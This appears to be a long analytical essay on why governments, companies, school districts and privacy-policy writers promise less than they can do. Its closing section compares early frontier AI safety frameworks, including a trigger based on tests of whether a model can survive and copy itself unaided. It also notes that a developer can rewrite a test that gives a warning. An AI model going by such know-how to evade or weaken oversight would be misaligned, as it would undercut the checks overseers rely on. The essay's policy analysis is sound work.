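The record partly supports the common claim that climate pledges are easily met. China pledged in 2009 to cut its carbon intensity, the carbon dioxide emitted per unit of GDP, by 40–45% between 2005 and 2020, and reported a cut of 48.4%. It also promised 1,200 gigawatts of wind and solar capacity by 2030 and passed that level in 2024.

China's domestic plan for 2021 to 2025 is a counterexample. It aimed to cut carbon intensity by 18%, but the government acknowledged in a 2023 mid-term review that progress was behind schedule, after energy-intensive industry had led the recovery from the pandemic. China has done best on targets that call for building equipment, where costs fell and its manufacturers were eager to sell. It has had more trouble with targets that also depend on the kind of economic growth it gets.

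Xi's speech gives mixed evidence of intent. He described the targets as China's "best efforts", which would mean no deliberate slack. But he also said that China would strive to do better than the 7–10% cut, which suggests that the government at least hoped to exceed it. He added that success would require a supportive and open international environment, when Western countries were putting tariffs on Chinese solar panels and electric cars. That sounds more like uncertainty about future costs than confidence that China had promised very little.

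### Pledges that were too ambitious

The climate record also includes plenty of promises that governments couldn't or wouldn't keep.

| Country | Pledge | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Canada | 6% below 1990 in 2008–2012 | Announced its withdrawal from Kyoto in 2011, when emissions were about 17% above 1990 |
| Japan | 25% below 1990 by 2020 | Replaced the target in 2013 with one about 3% above 1990 |
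| United States | At least 61% below 2005 by 2035 | Abandoned the target after cutting emissions by 17% |

Canada's case is the strongest evidence against the idea that binding targets make governments cautious. The Kyoto Protocol's targets were legally binding and carried a formal penalty, yet Canada accepted a target that it came nowhere near meeting. When Canada withdrew, its environment minister justified the decision partly by citing the billions of dollars it would otherwise have had to spend on allowances. The protocol let any party leave with a year's notice, so the effective penalty was never worse than the consequences of leaving.

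Japan made its pledge conditional on an agreement that included all major economies, and it dropped the pledge after the Fukushima accident in 2011 shut down its nuclear power stations. A more cautious target would have left room for such a shock. But Japan could drop the pledge and face little more than criticism from other governments, so the slack would have helped it little.

The American target changed with the president. A government has more reason to make an ambitious pledge when it gets the praise and its successor has to meet the target. A government can also use a pledge to constrain its successors, but that didn't work in the United States, which has now left the Paris Agreement twice.

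Departures of this kind distort the evidence about other countries' pledges. The Mail & Guardian reports that the gap between pledges and policies appeared to narrow in UNEP's 2026 report mostly because UNEP had taken the American pledge out of its totals. The remaining countries had made little progress. Pledges would therefore look more realistic to an analyst comparing the two years, although hardly any government had changed its promise or its policies.

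Late or missing pledges have a similar effect. All countries should have submitted new plans by September 2025, but only 64 had done so shortly before the UN climate conference that November. By the end of March 2026, PBL counted submissions from 104 of 180 countries. A government that is unsure what it can promise may prefer to submit late, and countries that have not submitted a pledge do not appear in any measure of slack.

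### Hedging and its rivals

Cheap renewables explain much of the slack in the first Paris pledges. According to the Mail & Guardian, the world has added renewable power capacity since 2015 three times as fast as the scenarios in UNEP's report of that year projected, and solar capacity seven times as fast. A government that made an honest forecast in 2015 would often have beaten that forecast.

This explanation is much weaker for the pledges countries wrote in 2025 and 2026. By then every government knew what solar panels cost, yet India, Russia and Türkiye chose targets that their existing policies would probably meet. The Soviet collapse is also a poor excuse now, because Russia still measures its pledge against 1990, more than three decades after its emissions fell.

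Equity is a serious reason for India to promise little. The average Indian accounts for 3.1 tonnes of emissions a year, compared with 6.4 tonnes worldwide and 17.6 tonnes for the average American, according to Rai. Indian governments have long argued that rich countries, which caused most of the warming so far, should make most of the cuts. That would justify a plan in which India's emissions keep rising, but it doesn't explain why the pledge should be weaker than the plan. The argument also doesn't apply to Russia, whose emissions per person are far above the world average.

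India's announcements are some of the best evidence that a country can pledge less than it plans to do. At the Glasgow climate conference in 2021, Prime Minister Narendra Modi promised to reach 500 gigawatts of non-fossil electricity capacity by 2030 and to cut projected emissions by a billion tonnes. The formal pledge India submitted the following year included neither number, although the government kept the 500 gigawatts as a domestic goal. Instead, India pledged that half of its generating capacity would be non-fossil by 2030, and it reached that share in 2025.

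India publicly stated its intention to reach 500 gigawatts, but put an easier target, a share of capacity, in the document that other countries would hold it to. This fits under-pledging better than a lack of ambition, because a country with no plans would have had nothing to leave out. It does not prove that India was hedging, however. India may have saved the 500 gigawatts for a later round of bargaining, or thought that a share of capacity was a fairer measure when nobody knew how much electricity it would need.

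Officials rarely state their motives directly, because anyone who admitted to promising less than planned would face immediate demands for more. Negotiators are more candid about other countries. Todd Stern, who led the American delegation in Paris, has argued that governments would have set lower targets if those targets had been legally binding, for fear of missing them. He had another reason to favour non-binding targets, because a treaty with binding ones would have needed the approval of a hostile Senate. The Paris negotiators still largely acted on his view.

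The treaty's targets are non-binding, yet many countries still made pledges with slack, while others promised far too much. The treaty's penalty can't explain this difference, because it is the same for everyone. Governments probably differ more in how much failure would hurt them at home. Chinese leaders present meeting national targets as a sign of competence, so missing one could harm them more than making a modest pledge would. An American president who sets a target for 2035 will have left office long before anyone can check whether it was met.

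## Easy targets inside companies

A branch manager who promises head office a sales figure for next year will usually still be in the job when the year ends, and may lose a bonus if the figure was too high. The manager therefore has a stronger reason for caution than a politician setting a distant climate target. Accountants use the term "budget slack" for the amount by which a manager's budget or target falls short of what the manager expects to achieve.

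Slack arises because the manager knows the local market better than head office, and head office needs that knowledge to set a sensible target. If the bonus depends on meeting the target, the manager gains by making the market sound worse than it is. The economist Michael Jensen (2003) argues that this teaches people to lie during target-setting, which often takes up six months of management time. The temptation grows under target ratcheting, in which head office uses this year's result to set next year's target. A good year then makes the next bonus harder to earn. A low target lets the manager earn this year's bonus without revealing how much more the branch could have sold.

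Suppose a branch could sell between 80 and 120 tractors in each of the next two years, with every number equally likely. The manager earns a €10,000 bonus in any year when the branch meets its target, and can stop selling at any point. Head office will accept any target of 90 or more. A target of 100 gives the manager a 50% chance of a bonus, and a target of 90 gives a 75% chance. The table shows the manager's expected bonuses over both years if head office ignores first-year sales when it sets the second target, and if it sets that target no lower than first-year sales.

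| First-year target | Expected bonuses, no ratcheting | Expected bonuses, ratcheting |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | €12,500 | €11,250 |
| 90 | €15,000 | €15,000 |

Ratcheting raises the advantage of the lower target from €2,500 to €3,750. A manager with a target of 100 has to sell 100 tractors to earn the first bonus and then faces the same target again, while a manager with a target of 90 can stop at 90 and keep that target. Stopping at 90 is expensive for the company, because in years when the branch could sell at least 90 tractors, it could sell 105 on average. Jensen proposes paying for results without reference to the budget, which removes the reason to argue for a low one.

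### How companies revise their targets

Companies often follow a soft one-way rule, raising targets more readily than they lower them. Leone and Rock (2002), in *Empirical tests of budget ratcheting*, found that budgets rose more after managers beat them than they fell after managers missed them by the same amount. They also examined how managers respond by using what discretion they have over when profits appear in the accounts. As SF Magazine's *Reversing the ratchet effect* explains, a manager who is ahead of plan can set aside more money to cover customers who may not pay, which lowers this year's profit and makes next year's target easier to reach.

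Indjejikian, Matějka and Schloetzer reviewed the research on this practice in *Target Ratcheting and Incentives* (2014). In *Measuring the Output Reduction due to Incentive Ratcheting in the Field* (2025), Bojilov, Brahm and Poblete report plenty of evidence that goals rise with past performance. They describe the evidence on how much output companies lose as a result as mixed, with most field estimates being only correlations.

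The evidence may be mixed partly because companies don't always raise targets as much as a good year suggests they could. An LSE article describes a survey of how far 666 entities based the earnings targets in their bonus plans on past performance. Wim Van der Stede, one of the survey's researchers, argues that managers who have been meeting their targets may get comparatively easy ones for a while. A manager who expects this has less reason to hide a good result.

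Missing a target is more serious. Van der Stede notes that managers who miss typically get no bonus for that year, and that anecdotal evidence suggests they can miss only a few times before they lose their jobs. In the inspection agency model, a penalty of that size would produce cautious pledges.

### Managers who propose low targets

The most direct evidence on what managers propose comes from an American retailer that introduced a bonus plan in which store managers helped set their own sales goals. Anderson, Dekker and Sedatole (2010), in *An empirical examination of goals and performance-to-goal*, compared goals and sales at 61 of the retailer's stores before and after the change. Goals fell, as one would expect if managers wanted to be sure of their bonuses.

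But the goals also became better predictors of sales. If managers had only been hiding what their stores could do, sales should have far exceeded the new goals. Anderson and colleagues attribute the greater accuracy partly to managers who met their goals but did not beat them, and partly to new information in the goals. Managers may therefore have been correcting some old goals that were too high. Accuracy alone does not show that managers were honest, though, because a manager who proposed a low goal and stopped selling after reaching it would also make the goal look accurate.

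A board of directors sets senior executives' targets. Kim, Matějka and Park (2023), in *Economic Determinants and Consequences of Performance Target Difficulty*, estimated how hard the earnings targets in annual bonus plans were at the start of the year. Targets were easier when markets were uncertain, when companies had reason to worry about losing their executives, and when the chief executive was hard to remove.

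The link with uncertainty fits the hedging explanation, but the other two may have different causes. A board that fears losing an executive may set an easy target as discreet extra pay, and an entrenched chief executive may have more bargaining power. In both cases the board could know that the target is easy.

### Managers who sell less than they could

Other studies look at managers who hold back performance, which, unlike promising little, leaves no visible slack. Bouwens and Kroos, in *Target ratcheting and effort reduction*, found that retail store managers who were doing well after three quarters of the year reduced their sales activity in the final quarter. Those who did so were more likely to beat their next annual target, which the company based on current sales.

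A Chilean drinks company, CCU, provides stronger evidence because it changed how it set goals. Before August 2016, supervisors in some of its sales units set goals as they saw fit. Some raised them sharply after a good month and others hardly did. CCU then moved these salespeople to a formula that its central sales division already used. For each product category, the goal for month *t* was

Goal(t) = 0.25·S(t−1) + 0.15·S(t−2) + 0.10·S(t−3) + 0.50·S(t−12)

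where S is the salesperson's sales in an earlier month. Selling 100 extra cases in June therefore raised the goal by 25 cases in July, 15 in August, 10 in September and 50 the following June. Later goals rose by 100 cases in total, exactly as much as the extra sales. About half of a salesperson's pay depended on sales relative to these goals.

The change increased ratcheting for people whose supervisors had done little of it, and reduced it for the rest. Bojilov and colleagues compared how sales changed in the two groups. Reducing ratcheting by one standard deviation, a typical difference between supervisors, raised sales by an average of 19%. Moving from no ratcheting to some had about twice the effect of moving from an average level to a high one. They estimate that removing ratcheting completely would raise sales by 34–39%, but treat this as an upper limit, since no company can credibly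 promise never to use what it learns from past sales.

Daily sales also fell as salespeople approached their monthly goals. Sales were 11.8% lower on days when salespeople had reached 90–100% of the goal than on days when they had reached less than 80%, and 27% lower once they had passed 120%. Some of this slowdown could have occurred because customers who stock up early in the month need less later. But the company's union complained in a 2017 document that goal-setting acted as a "brake on sales", and one salesperson told the union, "I just meet the goals".

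An earlier experiment at the same company makes the innocent explanation less likely. In *Incentives and Ratcheting in a Multiproduct Firm*, Brahm and Poblete (2018) raised the sales goal for one product category and lowered it for another. The lower goal made extra sales in that category more rewarding. Salespeople whose supervisors did not ratchet sold more of it, while those whose supervisors ratcheted heavily sold less.

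These losses may be unusually large. In laboratory work by Charness and colleagues, which Bojilov and colleagues describe, people restricted output only when there was little competition in the market, and CCU is Chile's largest drinks producer. Workers elsewhere may also respond less if they have had little time to learn how today's results affect tomorrow's goals. SF Magazine summarises research by Bol and Lill in which bank managers held back less when they trusted that their targets would not ratchet.

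### What became of public emissions targets

Companies also announce targets to the public, which, unlike a head office, can't adjust them or withhold a bonus. Climate targets are among the most common. According to *Emission Impossible* (Jones, 2026), 84% of companies in the S&P 500, an index of large American firms, disclosed one in 2025, compared with 34% in the broader Russell 3000.

Ioannou, Li and Serafeim (2016), in *The Effect of Target Difficulty on Target Completion*, used company reports to CDP, an organisation that collects climate data, to measure what share of each target a company had completed. Companies with harder targets completed a larger share, although one might expect cautious companies to meet their easy targets and bolder ones to fall short. The pattern was weaker where companies offered monetary rewards for meeting the targets.

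Harder targets may have motivated people to do more. But a company that has already found cheap ways to cut emissions can choose a harder target with little risk, so the study does not show that a reluctant company would do better by promising more.

The final outcomes were less encouraging. In *Limited accountability and awareness of corporate emissions target outcomes*, Jiang, Kim and Lu (2025) followed 1,041 companies with targets due in 2020. They included only targets that ran for more than three years and covered at least 80% of either a company's direct emissions or the emissions from energy it bought. The average target was a cut of about 24%.

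They counted a target as having disappeared if the company kept reporting other information to CDP but stopped reporting on the target before its deadline without having met it. They also compared countries that required companies to disclose environmental information with those that did not.

| Companies | Number | Met target | Missed target | Target disappeared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1,041 | 60.8% | 8.5% | 30.7% |
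| In countries with mandatory disclosure | 750 | 56.7% | 9.2% | 34.1% |
| In other countries | 291 | 71.5% | 6.5% | 22.0% |

The 2020 financial statements of Finnair, Finland's national airline, did not mention its target for that year but included new targets to roughly halve its emissions by 2025 and reach net zero by 2045, according to Columbia News Service's *How Companies are Shifting Climate Goalposts and Evading Accountability* (2025).

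Some companies may have dropped a target because they had replaced it with a tougher one. But Jiang and colleagues could work out some of the results from disclosed emissions, and 63% of those companies would have missed their targets. If the same were true of all 320 companies whose targets disappeared, about 290 companies, or 28% of the sample, would have fallen short, more than three times the number that reported a miss. The pandemic explains few of the disappearances, since only 15% happened in 2020.

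Targets disappeared more often where disclosure was mandatory, which is some evidence against the idea that scrutiny makes companies keep their promises. Jiang and colleagues suggest that companies under more pressure may find it less damaging to drop a target than to miss it openly. They also suggest that companies in less regulated countries may report their successes less accurately, which would make the comparison misleading.

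None of this shows how many companies promised less than they intended. A company that barely met its target counts as a success, just like one that beat it easily, so the 61% could include a good deal of slack.

### The price of missing a target

When a company misses an earnings target, its share price tends to fall, the press criticises it, and its chief executive is more likely to lose a bonus or the job. Among the 88 companies that missed their emissions targets, Jiang and colleagues found no significant change in share prices, media sentiment, environmental ratings or the number of environmental proposals from shareholders. With 88 companies, they could have missed a modest penalty, but they should have seen a large and consistent one.

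Most outsiders probably never knew about the missed targets. Jiang and colleagues found sustainability reports for 78 of these companies, and only 26 acknowledged the miss. The press covered just three cases, FedEx, Kraft Heinz and Gildan Activewear, all of which had admitted it themselves. Between the day before the news articles and ten days after, the share prices of FedEx and Kraft Heinz fell by about 4% and 6% relative to what the researchers would otherwise have expected. Both companies also faced environmental proposals from shareholders the following year. Share prices can fall for many reasons, but if the articles did cause these falls, investors penalized companies that admitted failing, while those that kept quiet avoided the penalty.

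Companies gain from announcing a target. Media sentiment towards them improved after they announced their 2020 targets, and so did their scores from two environmental rating providers. News outlets covered the announcements of 89 companies but the final results of only 51.

In the agency model's terms, a company earns credit for promising and faces almost no penalty for falling short, which should lead it to promise too much. An ambitious target even offers some protection. Companies that missed unambitious targets had lower environmental scores from the rating firm MSCI than companies that met their targets, but those that missed ambitious ones showed no such difference. Jiang and colleagues also found that companies that set targets in later years tended to have worse environmental records. They suggest that some of these companies had seen how lightly failure was penalized and announced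 targets they didn't intend to meet.

The model would predict even bolder promises than these companies made, since most met targets that were far from extreme. Managers may have feared consequences that were hard to measure, or wanted a target they could use to run the business. The companies in the sample were also larger and had better environmental records than others that reported to CDP, so they may have found their targets easier to meet.

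### Who rewards ambition

Some companies choose a standard that makes it harder to set a weak target. The Science Based Targets initiative approves corporate targets that match the pace of emissions cuts needed to limit global warming. By the end of 2022, it had approved 1,859 of the 3,904 corporate targets counted by Jiang and colleagues. Jody Grewal, who studied these targets with David Freiberg and George Serafeim, notes that companies have more influence over their targets under internal standards, but can gain credibility and a better reputation by accepting an outside one. A company that cares about its reputation may therefore give up the chance to build slack into its target.

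Investors do not seem to reward this ambition, at least at first. In *Corporate Emissions Target Announcements* (2025), Jiang, Kim and Lu examined 2,417 announcements and found that share prices tended to fall. They fell further when the company's disclosures were more credible, and the companies with the largest falls went on to cut their emissions more. Investors apparently expected those companies to spend money to keep their promises. The researchers' earlier study found no significant reaction to announcements, but it could measure share prices for only 90 companies.

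Jiang, Kim and Lu give two reasons why companies set targets anyway. Cutting emissions early may pay off if governments later introduce stricter climate rules, and some companies link executives' pay to environmental goals, which encourages executives to announce targets. A chief executive who can earn a bonus by setting a climate target may therefore announce a higher one, whereas a branch manager who earns a bonus by beating a sales target may argue for a lower one.

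## School spending floors and privacy policies

The Chilean drinks company CCU chose to raise its salespeople's goals after a good month and could have stopped doing so. American school districts face a similar ratchet but can't opt out, because federal law uses each year's special education spending to set the next year's minimum. Companies that publish privacy policies face a different one-way rule, under which a regulator can hold them to the promises they wrote.

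### How the spending floor works

The Individuals with Disabilities Education Act entitles children with disabilities to a free and suitable public education. The federal government paid about 16% of average special education spending per student in 2015, and states and districts paid the rest. The act's "maintenance of effort" rule is meant to stop districts from replacing state and local money with federal grants. A district generally may not spend less non-federal money on special education than it did the year before.

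A district can compare the two years in four ways and has to pass only one, according to *Local Educational Agency Eligibility* in the eCFR, the government's online edition of the regulations. It can count local money alone or local and state money together, and it can use either the total or the amount per student. If a district had 100 students in special education last year and has 95 this year, it can spend 5% less in total and still pass by keeping the amount per student the same.

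| Measure | Last year | This year | Meets the floor? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local money | $600,000 | $590,000 | No |
| Local and state money | $1,000,000 | $960,000 | No |
| Local money per student | $6,000 | $6,211 | Yes |
| Local and state money per student | $10,000 | $10,105 | Yes |

The district has cut its spending by $40,000 and still complies. But suppose enrolment had stayed at 100 and the district had spent an extra $50,000 of local money last year to try a new way of teaching reading. If it drops the trial and goes back to spending $1,000,000, it fails all four tests, with a shortfall of $50,000.

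The regulations have five exceptions. A district may spend less if special education staff leave voluntarily or for just cause, if it has fewer students with disabilities, or if it no longer has to run an exceptionally costly programme for a particular child. It may also spend less once it has finished paying for a long-term purchase, such as equipment or a building, or when a state fund takes over some of its most expensive cases. Separately, a district whose federal grant rises can reduce its own spending by up to half of the increase, provided it spends the savings on other school activities.

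Ending an unsuccessful trial doesn't by itself qualify a district for any of these exceptions. The district might still avoid the penalty if most of the money had gone on equipment, or if the teachers it hired for the trial resigned.

When a district falls short without an excuse, its state must repay the federal government the shortfall or the district's grant, whichever is lower. The failure does not lower the floor, so in the example the district would still have to spend $1,050,000 the following year.

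Disability Scoop's *Feds Ease Special Education Funding Rules* describes an earlier interpretation of the rule. Melody Musgrove, who ran the federal special education office, wrote in a letter that a district had to match only what it had actually spent the year before, even if that was less than required. On her reading, the district could have ended the trial and returned to its old floor for good, for a single $50,000 repayment. Under the current regulations, the state owes $50,000 for every year the district stays at $1,000,000, so the district saves nothing by cutting if the state passes the bill on.

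Rising costs make the rule less severe, because the comparison is not adjusted for inflation. If the cost of its ordinary services grew 3% a year, the district would be only $20,000 short in the year after the trial and would be above the floor the year after that. In a recession, when a district's income may not grow at all, a temporary increase would be much harder to absorb.

### What districts told the auditors

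The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, examined the rule after the 2008 recession had squeezed school budgets. For *Special Education* (2015), GAO surveyed officials in 49 states and Washington, D.C. It also contacted again 103 districts that had said in 2011 that they expected trouble meeting the floor, and 87 replied. It interviewed officials in 12 districts in Michigan, Texas and Virginia.

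Some of these officials described holding back new spending because it would raise the floor. One Texas district decided not to expand a sports programme for children with disabilities, which its own special education director had recommended, because it didn't want to commit to the higher cost while its budget was so uncertain. A Michigan official said that new technology or teaching methods can be expensive to introduce, and that a district risks falling out of compliance if it tries them and then drops them. Another district, in its survey response, blamed the rule for a lack of innovation "for fear of adding to the spending base".

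This is more direct evidence of motive than the laboratory games provided, because these officials gave the rule as their reason. They were also responsible for real budgets.

But GAO did not measure how common the behaviour was. The statements come from interviews and written comments, and the survey had no multiple-choice question about whether a district had held back spending. GAO had also selected the surveyed districts because they expected trouble, so their answers do not represent districts nationwide. School administrators also have a reason to emphasise the current rule's drawbacks, because they would benefit from a looser one.

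Other officials thought the floor made little difference. They often told GAO that their spending depended on each child's individual education plan, which the law requires the district to carry out. A disability advocate countered that the money available often determines what goes into the plan. When GAO asked the 87 districts about the rule's overall effect on students with disabilities, 27 called it positive, 20 called it negative, 33 said it had no effect, and the rest didn't know. When asked about its effect on other students, 37 called it negative and 10 positive. Of the 44 districts that had cut general education spending, 22 gave the floor as a reason.

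States reported that fewer than 1% of districts missed the floor in 2012–13. Even among the 87 districts that had expected trouble, only seven said they had missed it in any of three years. Some officials told GAO that the rising cost of special education kept their districts' spending above the floor, which is a simpler explanation than districts holding spending down in good years.

The rule can also make districts spend more than they need to. A Wisconsin official wrote that after the state required lower contributions to teachers' benefits, districts had to find other things to spend the money on. A New Jersey district missed the floor after it began sharing the cost of a special education director with a neighbour. The floor applies to money and not to services, so a district could comply by giving its special education teachers a raise and cutting services by the same amount. GAO's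 evidence shows that the rule discourages some increases and prevents some cuts, but not whether it raises or lowers total spending.

#### Loosening the floor

Many other federal education programmes set the floor at 90% of the previous year's spending and let the government waive it after a natural disaster or a collapse in a district's finances. GAO suggested that Congress consider a similar standard for special education. With a 90% floor, the district in the example could have spent up to about $1,111,000 during its trial and then returned to $1,000,000. But it could also have cut its spending by 10% every year, from $1,000,000 to $729,000 after three years.

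GAO also suggested letting districts make one-time spending increases that don't raise the floor. Districts could then try out extra spending without being allowed to make gradual cuts, though someone would have to stop them from labelling ordinary spending as temporary. Congress had not acted on either idea by February 2026, according to GAO.

#### A floor on conduct

The law bases a district's spending floor on what it spends, not what it promises, so a cautious district can protect itself only by doing less, not by promising a small sports programme and running a large one. The Texas district was deliberately doing less than it could, like the CCU salespeople who slowed down near their goals, so its accounts would show no slack.

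The comparison with AI developers is strongest where outsiders treat past practice as a minimum. A developer that delays one release for extra safety tests may face criticism if it skips them for the next, which gives it a reason not to run them at all. The comparison is weaker for written frameworks, because a developer can publish a modest framework and still run the extra tests.

### How the FTC enforces privacy promises

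A company can also promise less in its privacy policy than it does in practice. The United States has long had no general federal law on what these policies must say, although laws on health records and children's data, and some state laws, set requirements. But the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can take action against a company that breaks a promise it has published. California now also applies this approach to AI developers' own safety frameworks.

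The FTC relies on Section 5 of the FTC Act, which prohibits unfair or deceptive practices. Under the agency's policy statement on deception (FTC 1983), a statement, omission or practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably and is material, meaning likely to affect what they choose or do. The agency doesn't have to prove that the practice misled anyone, and it presumes that explicit claims are material.

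Vague wording gives a company only limited protection under this test. If reasonable consumers could understand a claim in two ways and one meaning is false, the company is liable for the false one. Fine print may not be enough to correct a misleading statement.

Suppose the maker of a fitness app sells users' running routes to advertisers, but its privacy policy mentions sharing data only with "trusted partners who help us serve you". A reasonable user might think this meant the company that stores the app's data, so the FTC could call the policy deceptive. The app's maker would be much safer if it stated plainly that it sells the routes to advertisers. The test therefore gives companies more reason to write permissive policies than vague ones. A company that doesn't sell data yet but might want to later could under-pledge by announcing now that it may.

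#### The Gateway Learning case

In 2004 the FTC settled its first case over a material change to a privacy policy. Gateway Learning, which sold the Hooked on Phonics reading products, had stated that it would not sell, rent or lend customers' information without their explicit consent. The FTC alleged that in April 2003 the company began renting customers' names, addresses and phone numbers to marketers, along with the age ranges and sex of their children. In June the company rewrote the policy to allow sharing with "reputable companies". It didn't tell existing customers, and it continued to rent out data it had collected under the old policy.

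Gateway's original privacy policy, which the FTC (2004) quoted in its complaint, allowed future changes if the company announced them on its website or by email and let customers opt out. The FTC alleged that Gateway hadn't followed this procedure, and counted the failure to notify customers as a separate deception.

The agency also called it unfair to apply the new policy to old data, regardless of what that policy allowed. The FTC's *Analysis of Proposed Consent Order to Aid Public Comment* (2004) explains that the change exposed customers to unwanted mail and calls they could not reasonably have avoided, without benefits large enough to justify it.

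Gateway settled without admitting that it had broken the law. It gave up the $4,608 it had earned from renting the data. It also had to obtain customers' active consent before sharing the old data or applying any later material change to information it already held. This was stricter than the condition Gateway had written for itself, since customers who ignored an email would now count as refusing.

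#### Changing a policy after collecting the data

The case created a partial one-way rule. Howard Beales, then the FTC's head of consumer protection, said, "You can change the rules but not after the game has been played." A company can loosen its policy for data it collects in future, but it needs consent to apply the looser policy to data it already has.

The FTC used the same theory in 2023 against 1Health.io, a genetic testing company that had allowed itself to share customers' data with a wider range of outside firms. The company paid $75,000 to settle this and other charges, including poor security. In 2024 the agency warned that quietly rewriting a policy to allow AI training on customers' data could also be unfair or deceptive, according to Privacy + Security Academy's *FTC Says If You Want to Use Data In a New Way* (2024). Gateway and 1Health.io both settled, so neither case tested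 the FTC's theory in court.

This rule gives a new company a reason to promise little. If a company with a million customers later wants to share their data, it can use all million records if it reserved that right from the start, but only 100,000 if it promised not to share anything and 10% of customers consent to the change. The strict promise makes sense only if it attracts enough extra customers, or if the company is confident that it will never want to share the data.

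#### How large the penalty is

Gateway and 1Health.io paid small amounts, and enforcement can also be slow. On 30 March 2026 the FTC proposed a settlement with the dating service OkCupid and its affiliate Match over data sharing that began in September 2014. According to the law firm Hudson Cook, the agency alleged that an unrelated company got access to millions of users' photos, locations and demographic details, although OkCupid's policy limited sharing to certain kinds of recipient.

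The proposed order bars the companies from misrepresenting their privacy practices, and later violations could bring fines, according to the National Law Review. But unlike many earlier FTC privacy orders, it doesn't require them to set up a compliance programme, according to the law firm Venable's summary, *FTC OkCupid Settlement* (2026).

A company that expected a penalty this mild to come more than a decade later would have little reason to hedge and might even promise too much. Companies may still fear legal costs and bad publicity, and they risk much larger penalties once they are under an FTC order. In 2019, Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion to settle charges that it had violated an earlier order. The law may therefore make companies that have already settled with the FTC much more cautious than other companies.

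### Whether liability made policies looser

Privacy policies have become longer and harder to read. *Privacy Policies over Time* (2020), which analyses about a million documents, reports that the median policy grew 74%, from 876 words in 2009 to 1,522 in 2019. The reading level it required rose from grade 11.9 (near the end of American high school) in 2000 to grade 13.2 in 2019. The most popular websites had the least readable policies.

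Reading level doesn't measure vagueness, however. The formula behind these figures, called Flesch-Kincaid, counts only the length of sentences and words:

Grade = 0.39 × (words per sentence) + 11.8 × (syllables per word) − 15.59

A policy could become more specific and less readable at the same time. "We may share your data if we need to" scores 1.0, easy enough for a six-year-old, but commits the company to almost nothing. "We disclose telephone numbers to advertising companies" scores 14.1, although it tells customers which data the company shares and with whom.

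New laws explain part of the growth. *Privacy Policies Across the Ages* (2022) finds that the average length of privacy policies roughly quadrupled between 2000 and 2021, and that it increased significantly after the European Union's privacy regulation, the GDPR, and California's consumer privacy act. Policies also became less readable around the times new rules arrived. Both laws require companies to disclose particular facts about what they do with data, so the extra words may have made policies more informative.

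The closest evidence of a law making policies less clear comes from American health websites. *The Privacy Policy Landscape After the GDPR* (2018) describes an earlier study of 24 policy documents from nine such sites. The study found that the policies became more descriptive but less clear and readable after HIPAA, the health privacy law. Nine websites are a very small sample. HIPAA also imposes privacy duties of its own, so its effect may differ from that of a regulator enforcing promises that companies chose to make.

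*A Longitudinal Measurement of Privacy Policy Evolution for Large Language Models* (2025) cites work that found the transparency of privacy policies consistently poor over two decades. If policies were vague throughout that period, their vagueness isn't strong evidence that any particular enforcement case changed how companies write them.

None of these studies isolates the effect of FTC enforcement, so they provide no causal evidence that liability made policies vaguer or more permissive. That explanation is plausible, but companies also collect and sell more data than they did in 2000, which alone would have made an honest policy more permissive. Many companies probably also copy standard wording from competitors or use their lawyers' templates.

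Researchers could look for hedging by comparing what policies permit with what companies do. A company has slack if, for example, it reserves the right to sell data but never sells it. If enforcement causes hedging, these unused permissions should become more common among a company's competitors after the FTC acts against it, and change less in industries the agency has left alone.

Privacy policies resemble AI safety frameworks more closely than tariff ceilings or school budgets do, because each company writes its own promise and chooses how much to promise. But the FTC's rule on retroactive changes protects people who shared their data under an earlier promise. An AI developer that weakens its framework before building its next model may have no similar group whose consent it needs. The developer may also gain more from a strict promise, because governments, journalists and business customers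 have strong reasons to read what a leading AI developer says about severe risks, while few customers compare privacy policies before signing up for a dating app.

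## What the first AI safety frameworks promised

The first frontier safety frameworks dealt mainly with AI models that did not exist yet and safeguards that nobody had finished building. Every version from before 2025 is now out of date, but those versions show what developers chose to promise before they had any experience of keeping or withdrawing such promises.

METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) set out the basic design. METR, a non-profit then called ARC Evals that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, wanted each developer to state which abilities it could not yet handle safely and which safeguards it would need for them. The developer would also explain how it would test for those abilities, whether it would pause if a model gained them before the safeguards were ready, and how outsiders could check that it was keeping its word.

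METR saw voluntary frameworks as a first step and hoped that regulators would learn from them. That gave developers a possible reason to promise little, since a voluntary promise might later become the legal minimum. The Chilean drinks salespeople were in much the same position, because good months raised their later goals.

### Six early promises

The table summarises six frameworks. The entries for Meta and Amazon come from METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), which compares twelve frameworks as they stood that December, so some wording may be later than the companies' first editions. The xAI entry describes the August 2025 version, which followed a draft in February.

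| Developer | Trigger | What must follow | How the text can change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2023 | A model could substantially raise the risk of catastrophic misuse, or passes half of a set of tests of whether it can survive and copy itself unaided | Pause training until security is strong enough, and release nothing until expert testers fail to get dangerous help from it | The board approves changes after consulting a separate trust |
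| OpenAI, 2023 | A model still rates "high" or "critical" for any type of risk after safeguards | No release at "high", and no further development at "critical" | Company leaders decide, and the board can reverse them |
| Google DeepMind, 2024 | A model shows early signs of a listed dangerous ability | Draw up a plan for safeguards | The company expects major changes as it learns |
| Meta, 2025 | A model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic attack, and Meta cannot reduce the risk | Stop development | Periodic updates |
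| xAI, 2025 | A model answers at least 1 in 20 requests for restricted information | No release | Periodic updates |
| Amazon, 2025 | Tests show that a model has crossed a critical threshold | No release without "appropriate safeguards" | Periodic updates |

Anthropic published its framework first. It based its AI safety levels (ASLs) on the rules for laboratories that handle dangerous germs. Anthropic (2023) placed Claude 2, its best model at the time, at ASL-2. It promised to pause training or delay releases whenever it could build stronger models before it could follow the safety procedures for the next level. In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a statement on the British government's proposals, Anthropic called this commitment perhaps the policy's "most notable aspect".

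Anthropic planned to test for ASL-3 abilities every three months and after every fourfold increase in a model's effective compute, which is the computing power used in training, adjusted for improvements in method. The company designed its tests to give a warning while a model would still need six times as much effective compute to reach the level of real concern. A model that fell just short of triggering the warning at one test could therefore have at most four times as much effective compute by the next, and would still need a further 1.5-fold increase to reach that level.

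If a test gave a warning before the security measures were ready, Anthropic would pause training and investigate. It might then conclude that the test was too sensitive, write a new one, update the policy and continue. Revising the test makes sense when it is badly designed, but it also lets the company that set the limit decide whether a model has reached it.

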